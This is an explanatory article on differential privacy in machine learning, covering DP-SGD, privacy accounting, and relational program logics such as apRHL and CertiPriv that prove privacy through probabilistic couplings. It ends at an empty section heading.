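# Relational Program Logics for Differentially Private Learning, and Whether Their Proofs Can Certify a Trained Model

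## What differential privacy promises about a training algorithm

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for computing on personal data. A randomized algorithm meets it when the output has nearly the same probability distribution whether or not any one person's data is in the input. Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have applied DP to statistics about their users and respondents. Researchers have also applied it to machine learning, where the output is a trained model, a file of the numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model behaves.

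Proving that an algorithm meets the standard requires comparing two runs of it on nearly identical datasets. Relational program logics are formal systems for deriving facts about such a pair of runs from the text of the program, using rules that a computer can check. Researchers have used these logics, and related machine-checked methods, to prove that certain learning algorithms are private. If such a proof exists for the algorithm that trained a model, what does it establish about the resulting model file?

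The answer matters because models can reveal their training data. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of it exactly or almost exactly when prompted, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. An observer may also be able to tell that a particular record was in the training data, which is damaging if everyone in that data had the same illness. Recent tests of such membership attacks on language models have found limited success. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run one of the strongest known attacks. It beat chance, but under typical training conditions it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tried several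 attacks on the Pythia family of language models, and none did significantly better than guessing. These results are only weak evidence about future attacks, whereas a differential privacy guarantee bounds the success of every attack, including those not yet invented.

### The definition

Two datasets are adjacent when they differ in one unit of data. Under the add/remove convention, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under the replace-one convention, the datasets have the same size and one record differs. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which gave private training its standard form, used add/remove, with one labelled image as the unit. A guarantee under one convention often carries over to the other, but with a worse constant, because replacing a record means removing one and adding another.

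An algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair $D, D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, an event that has probability 1% when the algorithm runs on one dataset has probability at most 2.72% on the other. The event can be anything about the output, such as the trained model completing a certain person's phone number.

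With $\delta=0$ the guarantee is called "pure" DP. A positive $\delta$ allows for failures, and *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) points out that the definition does not limit how bad they are. The protection may weaken slightly on rare occasions, or the secret may be revealed completely with probability $\delta$. For example, a procedure that publishes one record, picked at random from $N$, satisfies the replace-one definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/N$. This is why the usual advice is to keep $\delta$ far below $1/N$.

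The definition applies to the randomized procedure $M$ and the distribution of its outputs. A trained model is a single draw from that distribution, so it has no $\varepsilon$ of its own. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same fixed parameters is perfectly private. A second algorithm that outputs those parameters only when a certain person is in the data is not private at all, even though it can produce an identical file.

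### What an observer can infer

The inequality has an equivalent reading in terms of guesses. Suppose $D$ contains a certain record and $D'$ lacks it. An observer who knows both datasets sees the output and has to decide which one went in. The false positive rate (FPR) is how often the observer guesses "present" when the record is absent, and the false negative rate (FNR) is how often the guess is "absent" when the record is present. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, state that $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP if and only if, for every adjacent pair and every rule for guessing,

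$$\mathrm{FPR}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR}\ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}\ge 1-\delta .$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an observer with a 1% false positive rate detects the record at most 2.72% of the time. An observer with equal false positive and false negative rates is wrong at least 27% of the time. Both bounds are on probabilities over the algorithm's random choices, so they describe the range of possible training runs, not the particular run that took place.

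Membership inference is the practical version of this game, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, write the bound on such attacks as $\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$, where the true positive rate (TPR) is $1-\mathrm{FNR}$. A single attack that provably exceeds the bound refutes the claimed guarantee. The bound also holds against observers much stronger than a typical attacker. Abadi and colleagues allow for one who knows the whole training procedure, has the model's parameters and perhaps even controls the rest of the training data.

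### Noise, composition and post-processing

How much randomness an algorithm needs depends on how far one record can move its result. The sensitivity of a function $f$ is the largest change in its value between adjacent datasets:

$$\Delta f=\max_{D,D'}\lVert f(D)-f(D')\rVert .$$

For a function with several outputs, $\Delta_1$ measures the change by summing the absolute differences, and $\Delta_2$ measures it by ordinary Euclidean length.

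*Programming Language Techniques for Differential Privacy*, a 2016 survey by Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, uses the example of counting a hospital's patients over the age of 40. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity $\Delta_1 f$ is 1. The Laplace mechanism releases $f(D)$ plus noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $b=\Delta_1 f/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the scale is 10, and the noisy count lies within 30 of the true count 95% of the time. The mechanism is $\varepsilon$-differentially private because Laplace density falls off as $e^{-|x|/b}$, so shifting its centre by $\Delta_1 f$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta_1 f/b}=e^{\varepsilon}$.

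The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. It depends on $\Delta_2$, which for long vectors is often much smaller than $\Delta_1$, and that makes it attractive for machine learning. But shifting a Gaussian by $\Delta$ changes the logarithm of its density at a point $z$ by $(2z\Delta-\Delta^2)/2\sigma^2$, and this grows without limit as $z$ moves outward. No finite $\varepsilon$ covers every output, so the mechanism needs a positive $\delta$. The classical condition, for $\varepsilon<1$, is

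$$\sigma > \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta_2 f/\varepsilon .$$

With sensitivity 1, $\sigma=20$ and $\delta=10^{-7}$, this gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.286.

Sequential composition bounds the cost of several releases about the same data. If $M_1$ is $(\varepsilon_1,\delta_1)$-DP and $M_2$ is $(\varepsilon_2,\delta_2)$-DP, then releasing both outputs is $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2,\ \delta_1+\delta_2)$-DP, even if the analyst picks $M_2$ after seeing the first output. A hundred releases like the Gaussian one above therefore cost $\varepsilon=28.6$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. An "advanced" composition theorem trades some extra $\tilde\delta$ for a smaller $\varepsilon$. For $k$ releases that each satisfy $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP, the total is

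$$\Bigl(k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\tilde\delta)},\;\; k\delta+\tilde\delta\Bigr).$$

In the example, with $\tilde\delta=10^{-5}$, that only brings the total down to about 23.

Post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee. If $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP and $g$ is any computation that does not use the private data again, then $g(M(D))$ is also $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP. For example, rounding a noisy count of 212.7 to 213 loses no privacy, because "the rounded count is 213" is already an event about the noisy count. A company may likewise compress a privately trained model or put it behind a chat interface without weakening the guarantee. But further training on the same private records uses the data again, so composition applies.

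### Private training, step by step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, begins with random parameters $\theta$ and improves them in many small steps, each based on a random batch of examples. DP-SGD alters the inside of each step. The person running it fixes a sampling rate $q$, a clipping limit $C$, a noise multiplier $\sigma$, a step size $\eta$, an expected batch size $L$ and a number of steps $T$. Then, at every step, the algorithm does the following:

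1. Form a batch by including each training example independently with probability $q$. This is Poisson subsampling.
2. For each example $i$ in the batch, compute its gradient $g_i$, the vector along which the model's error on that example rises fastest.
3. Clip each gradient to length at most $C$ by replacing $g_i$ with $g_i/\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert_2/C)$. With $C=1$, the gradient $(3,4)$, of length 5, becomes $(0.6,0.8)$, while $(0.3,0.4)$ stays as it is.
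4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to the sum one draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every coordinate.
5. Divide the noisy sum by $L$, multiply by $\eta$, and subtract the result from $\theta$.
6. Return to the first step with the new parameters, until $T$ steps are done.

The privacy argument uses the tools above. Under add/remove adjacency, one example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most $C$, so the noisy sum is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity $C$. The parameter update is post-processing (*Adversary Instantiation*, 2021). An example left out of a randomly sampled batch has no influence on that step, so for small $\varepsilon$ sampling multiplies the step's privacy loss by roughly $q$. The steps compose adaptively, since each computes its gradients at parameters that earlier steps produced. The total privacy bound holds even for an observer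 who sees every intermediate model, and so also for one who sees only the last. Because clipping enforces the sensitivity bound, the argument does not depend on the network's design or on whether training goes well.

What remains is to add up the cost of thousands of steps, and there $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pairs do badly. A Gaussian mechanism satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, and picking one point on it before composing throws away the rest. Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Mironov proposed, keeps more of the shape. For an order $\alpha>1$, the Rényi divergence between two distributions is

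$$D_\alpha(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

and $M$ is $(\alpha,\rho)$-RDP if $D_\alpha(M(D)\Vert M(D'))\le\rho$ for every adjacent pair. Pure DP limits the largest ratio of probabilities. RDP limits an average of that ratio's powers, which can be finite even when the ratio itself has no upper limit, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it turns into pure DP.

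A release with Gaussian noise satisfies $(\alpha,\rho)$-RDP with $\rho=\alpha\Delta_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the values of $\rho$ for several releases add when they have the same order $\alpha$. An $(\alpha,\rho)$-RDP guarantee converts into a $(\rho+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1},\ \delta)$-DP guarantee for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. In the running example of a hundred releases with $\sigma=20$, the total $\rho$ is $\alpha/8$. Choosing the best order, about 10.6, gives $\varepsilon\approx2.5$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$, compared with 28.6 from adding up the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pairs.

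Abadi and colleagues found a similar gap for DP-SGD itself, using a method that tracks essentially the same moments under another name. For the same training, with $q=0.01$, $\sigma=4$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and 10,000 steps, their accounting gives $\varepsilon\approx1.26$ and advanced composition gives about 9.34. A reported $\varepsilon$ is a proven upper bound, so it depends on how tight the proof is as well as on the algorithm.

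### Why check the proofs by computer

The better bounds require harder proofs. Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, gives three rules for converting RDP to DP and notes that the tightest is by far the hardest to prove. Sato also warns that changing one line of a program can break its privacy.

For example, suppose a programmer implementing DP-SGD clips the batch's average gradient once instead of clipping each example's gradient separately. One example with an enormous gradient can then reverse the direction of the clipped average, changing it by $2C$, while the noise is scaled for a change of only $C/L$. With an expected batch size of $L = 600$, the noise may be too small by a factor of 1,200. The code looks right because it still bounds the update's length and adds noise, and clipping the average is usually good enough in non-private training.

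Experts have published mistakes of this sort. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) report in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* that many published algorithms violate the privacy they claim. The best-known cases are variants of Sparse Vector, a method for finding which of many queries exceed a threshold. In deep learning, *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) audited an open-source private training algorithm with a claimed guarantee of $(0.21, 10^{-5})$ and showed, with 99.9999999% confidence, that the implementation did not meet it.

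Barthe and colleagues call checking by hand subtle and tedious, and think it unworkable for large programs. Sato sorts the alternatives into three families. Relational logics prove privacy by pairing the random choices of two runs, which is called a coupling. Type systems track sensitivity through a program. The third family states the definitions and theorems directly in a proof assistant, software that accepts a proof only if every inference is valid. All three require a lot of work from the programmer. Cebere and colleagues observe that formal languages for DP are little used in practice, partly because they fit poorly into existing data pipelines.

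So a checked proof usually concerns one object and the model comes from another. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) notes more generally that people typically prove DP for an idealized algorithm and then deploy a concrete implementation. The theorem's $\varepsilon$ limits what the model can disclose about a person in its training data only if several separate claims hold. The theorem must be about the right program, with the right adjacency and unit of privacy. The code must do what the program does. Even Abadi and colleagues analysed independently sampled batches but, for efficiency, formed them in practice by shuffling the data and dividing it up. Someone must have run that code, unaltered, on the data in question with the stated settings, and that run must have produced the model file.

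## How a relational program logic proves privacy with couplings

Most program verification concerns a single run of a program. Its basic formula is the Hoare triple, $\{\Phi\}\;c\;\{\Psi\}$, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. The triple means that if the precondition $\Phi$ is true of the variables before the program $c$ runs, then the postcondition $\Psi$ is true of them afterwards. For example, $\{x\ge 0\}\;x\leftarrow x+1\;\{x\ge 1\}$ is a true triple. A program logic has a rule for each construct of the programming language, so a proof can follow the program's text and combine facts about its parts into a fact about the whole program.

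Differential privacy compares what a program does on two datasets, so it does not fit into a Hoare triple, which describes a single run. In *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*, Benton (2004) made such comparisons possible by treating program properties as relations between two runs, and used these relations to prove that certain compiler optimizations are correct. In the notation of later logics, $x\langle1\rangle$ and $x\langle2\rangle$ are the values of the variable $x$ in runs 1 and 2. Suppose both runs execute $y\leftarrow 2x$. If $x\langle1\rangle=x\langle2\rangle+1$ beforehand, then $y\langle1\rangle=y\langle2\rangle+2$ afterwards.

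In this notation, the precondition of a privacy claim is that the two runs start with adjacent datasets. The natural postcondition is that their outputs are equal, but a private program adds random noise, and two independent draws will rarely match. The logic therefore has to relate two distributions of outputs rather than two particular outputs.

### Pairing the random choices

A coupling of two distributions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ is a joint distribution over pairs. Taken alone, the first member of the pair follows $\mu_1$ and the second follows $\mu_2$. Two fair coins have many couplings, including these:

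| Coin 1, coin 2 | Independent | Identical | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| tails, heads | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In every column each coin lands heads half the time.

A lifting turns a relation between values into a relation between distributions. Two distributions satisfy the lifting of a relation $R$ if they have a coupling that gives positive probability only to pairs in $R$. The "identical" column shows that two fair coins satisfy the lifting of equality, and the "opposite" column shows that they also satisfy the lifting of inequality. The lifting of equality holds exactly when the two distributions are the same, since a coupling confined to equal pairs gives both members of the pair the same distribution.

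A prover may choose whichever coupling is convenient, because a claim that compares two output distributions is true or false regardless of how the runs share their randomness (Hsu, 2017, *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*). The coupling exists only in the proof, so nobody has to run the program with shared randomness.

Hsu illustrates this with a cipher that encrypts one secret bit $s$. The program flips a fair coin to get a key $k$, then outputs $k$ if $s=0$ and the opposite of $k$ if $s=1$. The proof compares this program with one that ignores $s$ and outputs its own coin flip. The coupling makes the two flips identical if $s=0$ and opposite if $s=1$, so the outputs agree in both cases. The encrypted bit is therefore distributed like a fair coin whatever the secret is. Apart from choosing the couplings, the proof is ordinary reasoning about equal and opposite bits. In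 2009, Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin designed a logic called pRHL for such proofs in cryptography, and Hsu's thesis shows that a pRHL proof describes how to construct a coupling.

### Couplings with a privacy cost

Exact couplings are too strict for differential privacy, which allows the two output distributions to differ a little. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have no coupling in which they always agree.

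Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, measure the difference between two distributions with the $\varepsilon$-DP divergence:

$$\Delta_\varepsilon(\mu_1,\mu_2)=\sup_{E}\bigl(\mu_1(E)-e^{\varepsilon}\mu_2(E)\bigr),$$

where $E$ ranges over all events. A program $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private exactly when $\Delta_\varepsilon(M(D),M(D'))\le\delta$ for every adjacent pair, because this is the original inequality with one term moved across. Let $\mu_1$ be the fair coin and $\mu_2$ the biased one. The worst event is tails, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.1 at $\varepsilon=0$ and about 0.058 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and it reaches zero at $\varepsilon=\ln 1.25\approx0.223$.

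An approximate lifting replaces the single coupling with two joint distributions, a left witness $\mu_L$ and a right witness $\mu_R$. The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-approximate lifting of $R$ relates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ if there are witnesses that meet three conditions:

1. The first members of pairs drawn from $\mu_L$ follow $\mu_1$, and the second members of pairs drawn from $\mu_R$ follow $\mu_2$.
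2. Both witnesses give positive probability only to pairs in $R$.
3. $\Delta_\varepsilon(\mu_L,\mu_R)\le\delta$.

For the two coins and the relation of equality, $\mu_L$ gives probability 0.5 to both heads and 0.5 to both tails, while $\mu_R$ gives them 0.6 and 0.4. These witnesses establish the lifting with $\varepsilon=0.223$ and $\delta=0$. The coins now agree in every pair, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for the difference between their distributions.

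When $R$ is equality, an approximate lifting of the two output distributions is the DP inequality in another form. For any set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]=\mu_L(\{(s,s):s\in S\})\le e^{\varepsilon}\mu_R(\{(s,s):s\in S\})+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The two equalities hold because the witnesses assign probability only to equal pairs and have the right marginals, and the inequality is the third condition. Conversely, if $M$ is private, placing each output distribution on the equal pairs gives suitable witnesses. We can therefore prove privacy by constructing an approximate lifting of equality for every adjacent pair of datasets.

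Researchers have used several definitions of lifting for relations other than equality. Early work used a single witness. Hsu adds a dummy value that can pair with any output, which makes liftings easier to manipulate. In 2017, Hsu considered the proper definition still unsettled. This does not affect the final privacy claim, because the conclusion is always a lifting of equality.

### The rules of apRHL

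Approximate probabilistic relational Hoare logic (apRHL) constructs these liftings from the text of two programs. Barthe, Köpf and colleagues introduced it in 2012, in *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy*. Its formulas, called judgments, have the form

$$\vdash c_1\sim_{(\varepsilon,\delta)}c_2:\Phi\Longrightarrow\Psi .$$

This means that if $c_1$ and $c_2$ run from any two memories that satisfy $\Phi$, one from each, then the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-approximate lifting of $\Psi$ relates the two distributions of final memories. A memory here assigns a value to each of the program's variables. For a privacy claim, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same program, $\Phi$ is adjacency of the datasets, and $\Psi$ is equality of the released outputs.

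Assignments are free. If run 1 executes $x\leftarrow e_1$ and run 2 executes $x\leftarrow e_2$, then

$$\vdash x\leftarrow e_1\sim_{(0,0)}x\leftarrow e_2:\;\Psi[e_1\langle1\rangle/x\langle1\rangle,\;e_2\langle2\rangle/x\langle2\rangle]\Longrightarrow\Psi .$$

The square brackets mean "with the new expressions substituted for $x$". To obtain $y\langle1\rangle=y\langle2\rangle+2$ after $y\leftarrow2x$, for instance, one needs $2x\langle1\rangle=2x\langle2\rangle+2$ before it.

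Sampling is where privacy cost enters. Let $\mathrm{Lap}(e,b)$ stand for a draw of Laplace noise with scale $b$, centred on $e$. The rule is

$$\vdash x\xleftarrow{\$}\mathrm{Lap}(e_1,b)\sim_{(k/b,\,0)}x\xleftarrow{\$}\mathrm{Lap}(e_2,b):\;\lvert e_1\langle1\rangle-e_2\langle2\rangle\rvert\le k\Longrightarrow x\langle1\rangle=x\langle2\rangle .$$

If the centres are at most $k$ apart, the prover may add $k/b$ to the privacy loss and treat the two samples as equal from then on. This proof step restates the privacy guarantee of the Laplace mechanism.

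For programs that run one piece of code after another, apRHL adds up the costs. The premises stand above the line and the conclusion below it:

$$\frac{\vdash c_1\sim_{(\varepsilon_1,\delta_1)}c_2:\Phi\Longrightarrow\Theta\qquad\vdash d_1\sim_{(\varepsilon_2,\delta_2)}d_2:\Theta\Longrightarrow\Psi}{\vdash c_1;d_1\sim_{(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2,\,\delta_1+\delta_2)}c_2;d_2:\Phi\Longrightarrow\Psi}$$

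The rule joins couplings into a coupling of the complete runs. The coupling of $c_1$ and $c_2$ produces only pairs of memories that satisfy $\Theta$. For every such pair, the judgment about $d_1$ and $d_2$ supplies a coupling of their runs from those memories.

The sequential composition theorem is a special case of this rule. Suppose the earlier code computes a private result $r$ from the dataset, and the later code is private for each fixed $r$. Let $\Theta$ be "the datasets are adjacent and $r\langle1\rangle=r\langle2\rangle$". Because $r$ is the same in both runs, they use the same algorithm for the later step, and the rule gives the theorem's total for releasing both results. If the later step does not read the dataset, it adds $(0,0)$ to the total, which is the post-processing property.

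The rule is more general than the composition theorem because $\Theta$ can be a relation other than equality. For example, it can be "the two sums differ by at most 1,000", where the sums are intermediate values that are not private and that the program never releases. Barthe and colleagues point out that this freedom lets apRHL prove privacy where the composition theorem is not enough, as with Above Threshold, whose privacy loss does not grow with the number of queries it checks.

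The standard rule for "if $b$ then ... else ..." requires $\Phi$ to imply $b\langle1\rangle=b\langle2\rangle$. Both runs then take the same branch, so the prover compares only matching branches. If $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ bounds the privacy loss in each comparison, it also bounds the privacy loss for the whole conditional.

The loop rule has a similar requirement. It needs an invariant, an assertion $\Phi$ that holds before the loop and after every pass. For a loop that makes at most $N$ passes,

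$$\frac{\Phi\Rightarrow b\langle1\rangle=b\langle2\rangle\qquad\vdash c_1\sim_{(\varepsilon,\delta)}c_2:\Phi\wedge b\langle1\rangle\Longrightarrow\Phi}{\vdash\text{while }b\text{ do }c_1\sim_{(N\varepsilon,\,N\delta)}\text{while }b\text{ do }c_2:\Phi\Longrightarrow\Phi\wedge\neg b\langle1\rangle}$$

When the two runs execute different commands, apRHL has one-sided rules that compare a command in one run with "skip", the command that does nothing, in the other. A one-sided loop must be certain to terminate. The consequence rule lets a prover assume more at the start, conclude less at the end, or state a looser privacy bound than necessary.

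### A clipped sum, line by line

The following program adds up a list $a$ of non-negative whole numbers, counting no entry as more than 1,000, and releases the total with noise:

```
s ← 0
i ← 0
while i < length(a) do
    s ← s + min(a[i], 1000)
    i ← i + 1
x ← Lap(s, 1000)
```

Suppose run 1 has the list [200, 700, 5000] and run 2 has [200, 700]. The clipped sums are 1,900 and 900. We want to prove that releasing $x$ has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon=1$ for these lists and for any pair in which one list has an extra record at the end.

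The loop rule does not apply directly because it requires the tests in the two runs to agree, and after two passes $i<\mathrm{length}(a)$ is true in run 1 and false in run 2. Hsu handles a similar mismatch, between two programs that flip a coin different numbers of times, by splitting the longer loop. A loop "while $b$ do $c$" is equivalent to "while $b$ and $b'$ do $c$" followed by "while $b$ do $c$". If $N$ is the length of the shorter list, we can split run 1's loop using $i<N$ as $b'$. The first $N$ passes then match run 2's passes exactly, and a one-sided rule can handle the remaining pass.

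In the derivation below, each assertion holds after the code on its line. The assertions beside the "while" lines are the loop invariants. The lists never change, so the starting assumption holds throughout.

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Relation between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| *start* | *start* | $a\langle1\rangle$ is $a\langle2\rangle$ with one record appended; $\mathrm{length}(a\langle2\rangle)=N$ |
| `s ← 0` | `s ← 0` | $s\langle1\rangle=s\langle2\rangle$ |
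| `i ← 0` | `i ← 0` | $s\langle1\rangle=s\langle2\rangle$ and $i\langle1\rangle=i\langle2\rangle=0$ |
| `while i < length(a) and i < N do` | `while i < length(a) do` | $s\langle1\rangle=s\langle2\rangle$ and $i\langle1\rangle=i\langle2\rangle\le N$ |
| `s ← s + min(a[i], 1000)` | `s ← s + min(a[i], 1000)` | $s\langle1\rangle=s\langle2\rangle$ and $i\langle1\rangle=i\langle2\rangle<N$ |
| `i ← i + 1` | `i ← i + 1` | $s\langle1\rangle=s\langle2\rangle$ and $i\langle1\rangle=i\langle2\rangle\le N$ |
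| *loop ends* | *loop ends* | $s\langle1\rangle=s\langle2\rangle$ and $i\langle1\rangle=i\langle2\rangle=N$ |
| `while i < length(a) do` | `skip` | $0\le s\langle1\rangle-s\langle2\rangle\le1000\,(i\langle1\rangle-N)$ and $N\le i\langle1\rangle\le N+1$ |
| `s ← s + min(a[i], 1000)` | | $0\le s\langle1\rangle-s\langle2\rangle\le1000\,(i\langle1\rangle-N+1)$ and $i\langle1\rangle=N$ |
| `i ← i + 1` | | $0\le s\langle1\rangle-s\langle2\rangle\le1000\,(i\langle1\rangle-N)$ and $i\langle1\rangle=N+1$ |
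| *loop ends* | | $0\le s\langle1\rangle-s\langle2\rangle\le1000$ |
| `x ← Lap(s, 1000)` | `x ← Lap(s, 1000)` | $x\langle1\rangle=x\langle2\rangle$ |

In the example, both sums are 900 after the shared passes. Run 1's extra pass adds $\min(5000,1000)=1000$ to its own sum only. Everything up to that point is deterministic and has privacy parameters $(0,0)$. The Laplace rule, with $k=1000$ and $b=1000$, then lets the proof treat the two samples as equal, with parameters $(1,0)$. The sequence rule adds the parameters, so the whole program has parameters $(1,0)$.

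For example, the released value is at least 1,900 about 50% of the time in run 1 and about 18.4% in run 2, a ratio of $e$, or about 2.72.

Without clipping, the derivation would fail in the one-sided loop. The sums would differ by the value of the extra record, which has no upper limit, so no value of $k$ would satisfy the Laplace rule for every adjacent pair. For these lists, the difference would be 5,000 and the privacy loss would be 5.

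The full add/remove guarantee must also cover an extra record at any position $j$ in the list. For this, the prover splits the loop at $j$, handles the extra pass alone, and pairs the remaining passes so that $i\langle1\rangle=i\langle2\rangle+1$. The inequality must also hold with the datasets exchanged, which the same derivation proves with the runs swapped.

The replace-one convention is simpler because the two lists have equal length, so the two loops make the same number of passes and no splitting is necessary. Barthe, Köpf and colleagues verified a very similar program, PartialSum, for equal-length lists that differ in one entry by at most a fixed amount. Every clipped entry here lies between 0 and 1,000, so replacing one changes the sum by at most 1,000, and the bound on privacy loss is again 1.

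A person has to find the split and the invariants, but much of this sensitivity reasoning is routine, and a later language, Fuzzi, automates it.

### What a derivation guarantees

A program logic is sound if every judgment its rules can derive is true under the mathematical definition of what programs do. Hsu proves that apRHL is sound by checking that each rule leads from true premises to a true conclusion. A derivation for the clipped sum therefore proves the privacy bound for every adjacent pair of lists and every set of outputs, which testing could not do.

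Failure to find a derivation is much weaker evidence, because some private programs may have no derivation in apRHL. The rules can relate only programs that are certain to terminate, and Hsu left open whether they can prove every true judgment about such programs.

Even if the logic is sound, we still have to trust several things, first that the judgment states the right privacy guarantee. In the example, the postcondition mentions only $x$. The final values of $s$ and $i$ still differ between the runs, so the theorem does not guarantee the extra person's privacy against someone who can also read those variables.

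The program semantics, the mathematical definition of what each command does, must also match how the computer executes those commands. In apRHL's semantics, whole numbers can be arbitrarily large and a Laplace draw has exactly the stated probabilities. The semantics also doesn't model running time. Run 1 makes one more pass than run 2, so an observer who could time the program precisely might learn something that the theorem does not cover.

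Finally, a person or a program has to check the derivation. In CertiPriv, the framework that Barthe, Köpf and colleagues built for apRHL in 2012, the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) does this. Barthe and colleagues also proved the soundness of each apRHL rule as a separate Coq lemma, so users don't have to take the rules on trust. Users still have to trust Coq's type checker, which verifies finished proofs, and a few mathematical assumptions. One library that CertiPriv uses axiomatizes the numbers from 0 to 1, and the developers assumed the connection between those numbers and Coq's real numbers instead of proving it.

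According to *Formalization of security* (2026), later proofs, including one of the Sparse Vector algorithm, used a different tool, EasyCrypt. EasyCrypt hands many routine steps to automatic solvers, which saves work but makes the proofs depend on the solvers being correct. Hsu wrote the thesis's derivations on paper. EasyCrypt prototypes could check versions of these derivations, but the prototypes' rules did not precisely match those in the thesis.

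### What CertiPriv proved

Earlier systems for verifying privacy assumed that the basic noise mechanisms were private and checked only how programs combined them. Barthe and colleagues used CertiPriv to prove from first principles that the Laplace and exponential mechanisms are private. The exponential mechanism chooses an item at random, favouring those with high scores. In the journal version of the paper, Barthe, Köpf and colleagues added proofs for the Gaussian mechanism and for an algorithm that chooses $k$ central points in a dataset.

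One of the 2012 case studies, SmartSum, releases running totals of a stream of numbers. It divides the stream into chunks, and processing each chunk adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the privacy bound. Two adjacent streams differ in only one chunk, and the two runs do the same thing on all the others. CertiPriv's more general loop rule counts only the pass where the runs differ, so the total is at most $2\varepsilon$ however long the stream is. The ordinary loop rule would add $2\varepsilon$ for every chunk.

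Another case study shows how the choice of logic can affect the reported $\varepsilon$. The algorithm looks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network, while hiding whether any particular link exists. It outputs the points in a random order without a standard noise mechanism, so the proof must compare the probabilities of each choice directly. The original hand proof gave a bound of $\varepsilon$, but the 2012 derivation gave $5\varepsilon/4$.

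The gap came from bounding both directions of the DP inequality at once. In one direction, the choices that avoid the link's two endpoints add a total of $\varepsilon$ to the privacy bound, and choosing an endpoint adds nothing. In the other, only choosing an endpoint adds to the bound, by $\varepsilon/4$. CertiPriv's original rules used the larger amount for each choice, so their bound was the sum of the two. The journal version includes an asymmetric logic that handles each direction separately, and Barthe and colleagues used it to obtain a better bound.

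### Continuous noise

The semantics of apRHL covers only discrete distributions, whose possible outcomes can be listed one by one. *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) notes that the same is true of many apRHL variants. The clipped sum therefore uses a discrete version of Laplace noise that produces whole numbers. Most published algorithms, including DP-SGD, use continuous noise. Sums over outcomes then become integrals, and witness distributions are technically harder to construct.

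Sato (2016), in *Approximate Relational Hoare Logic for Continuous Random Samplings*, avoids witnesses altogether. For a set $A$ of outcomes of run 1, let $R(A)$ be the set of all outcomes of run 2 that $R$ relates to some member of $A$. In Sato's definition, the lifting of $R$ holds if

$$\mu_1(A)\le e^{\varepsilon}\mu_2(B)+\delta\quad\text{whenever }R(A)\subseteq B ,$$

for all measurable sets $A$ and $B$, together with the corresponding condition in the other direction. When $R$ is equality, taking $B=A$ gives the DP inequality at once. For equality on a discrete set of outcomes, Sato proves that this lifting and the one with witnesses coincide. Sato used the extended logic to verify Above Threshold with real-valued queries.

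Even when a logic supports continuous noise, its sequence and loop rules add up $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pairs, which gives much larger totals for private training than RDP does. Hsu adds a loop rule for advanced composition, which narrows the gap somewhat, and later relational logics work with RDP directly. Other researchers are extending the range of programs that these logics can handle. *Iris in Lean* (2026) cites a June 2026 paper by Haselwarter and colleagues, *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic*. Higher-order programs can pass functions to one another, and separation logic extends Hoare logic to programs that use pointers.

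### Turning two runs into one program

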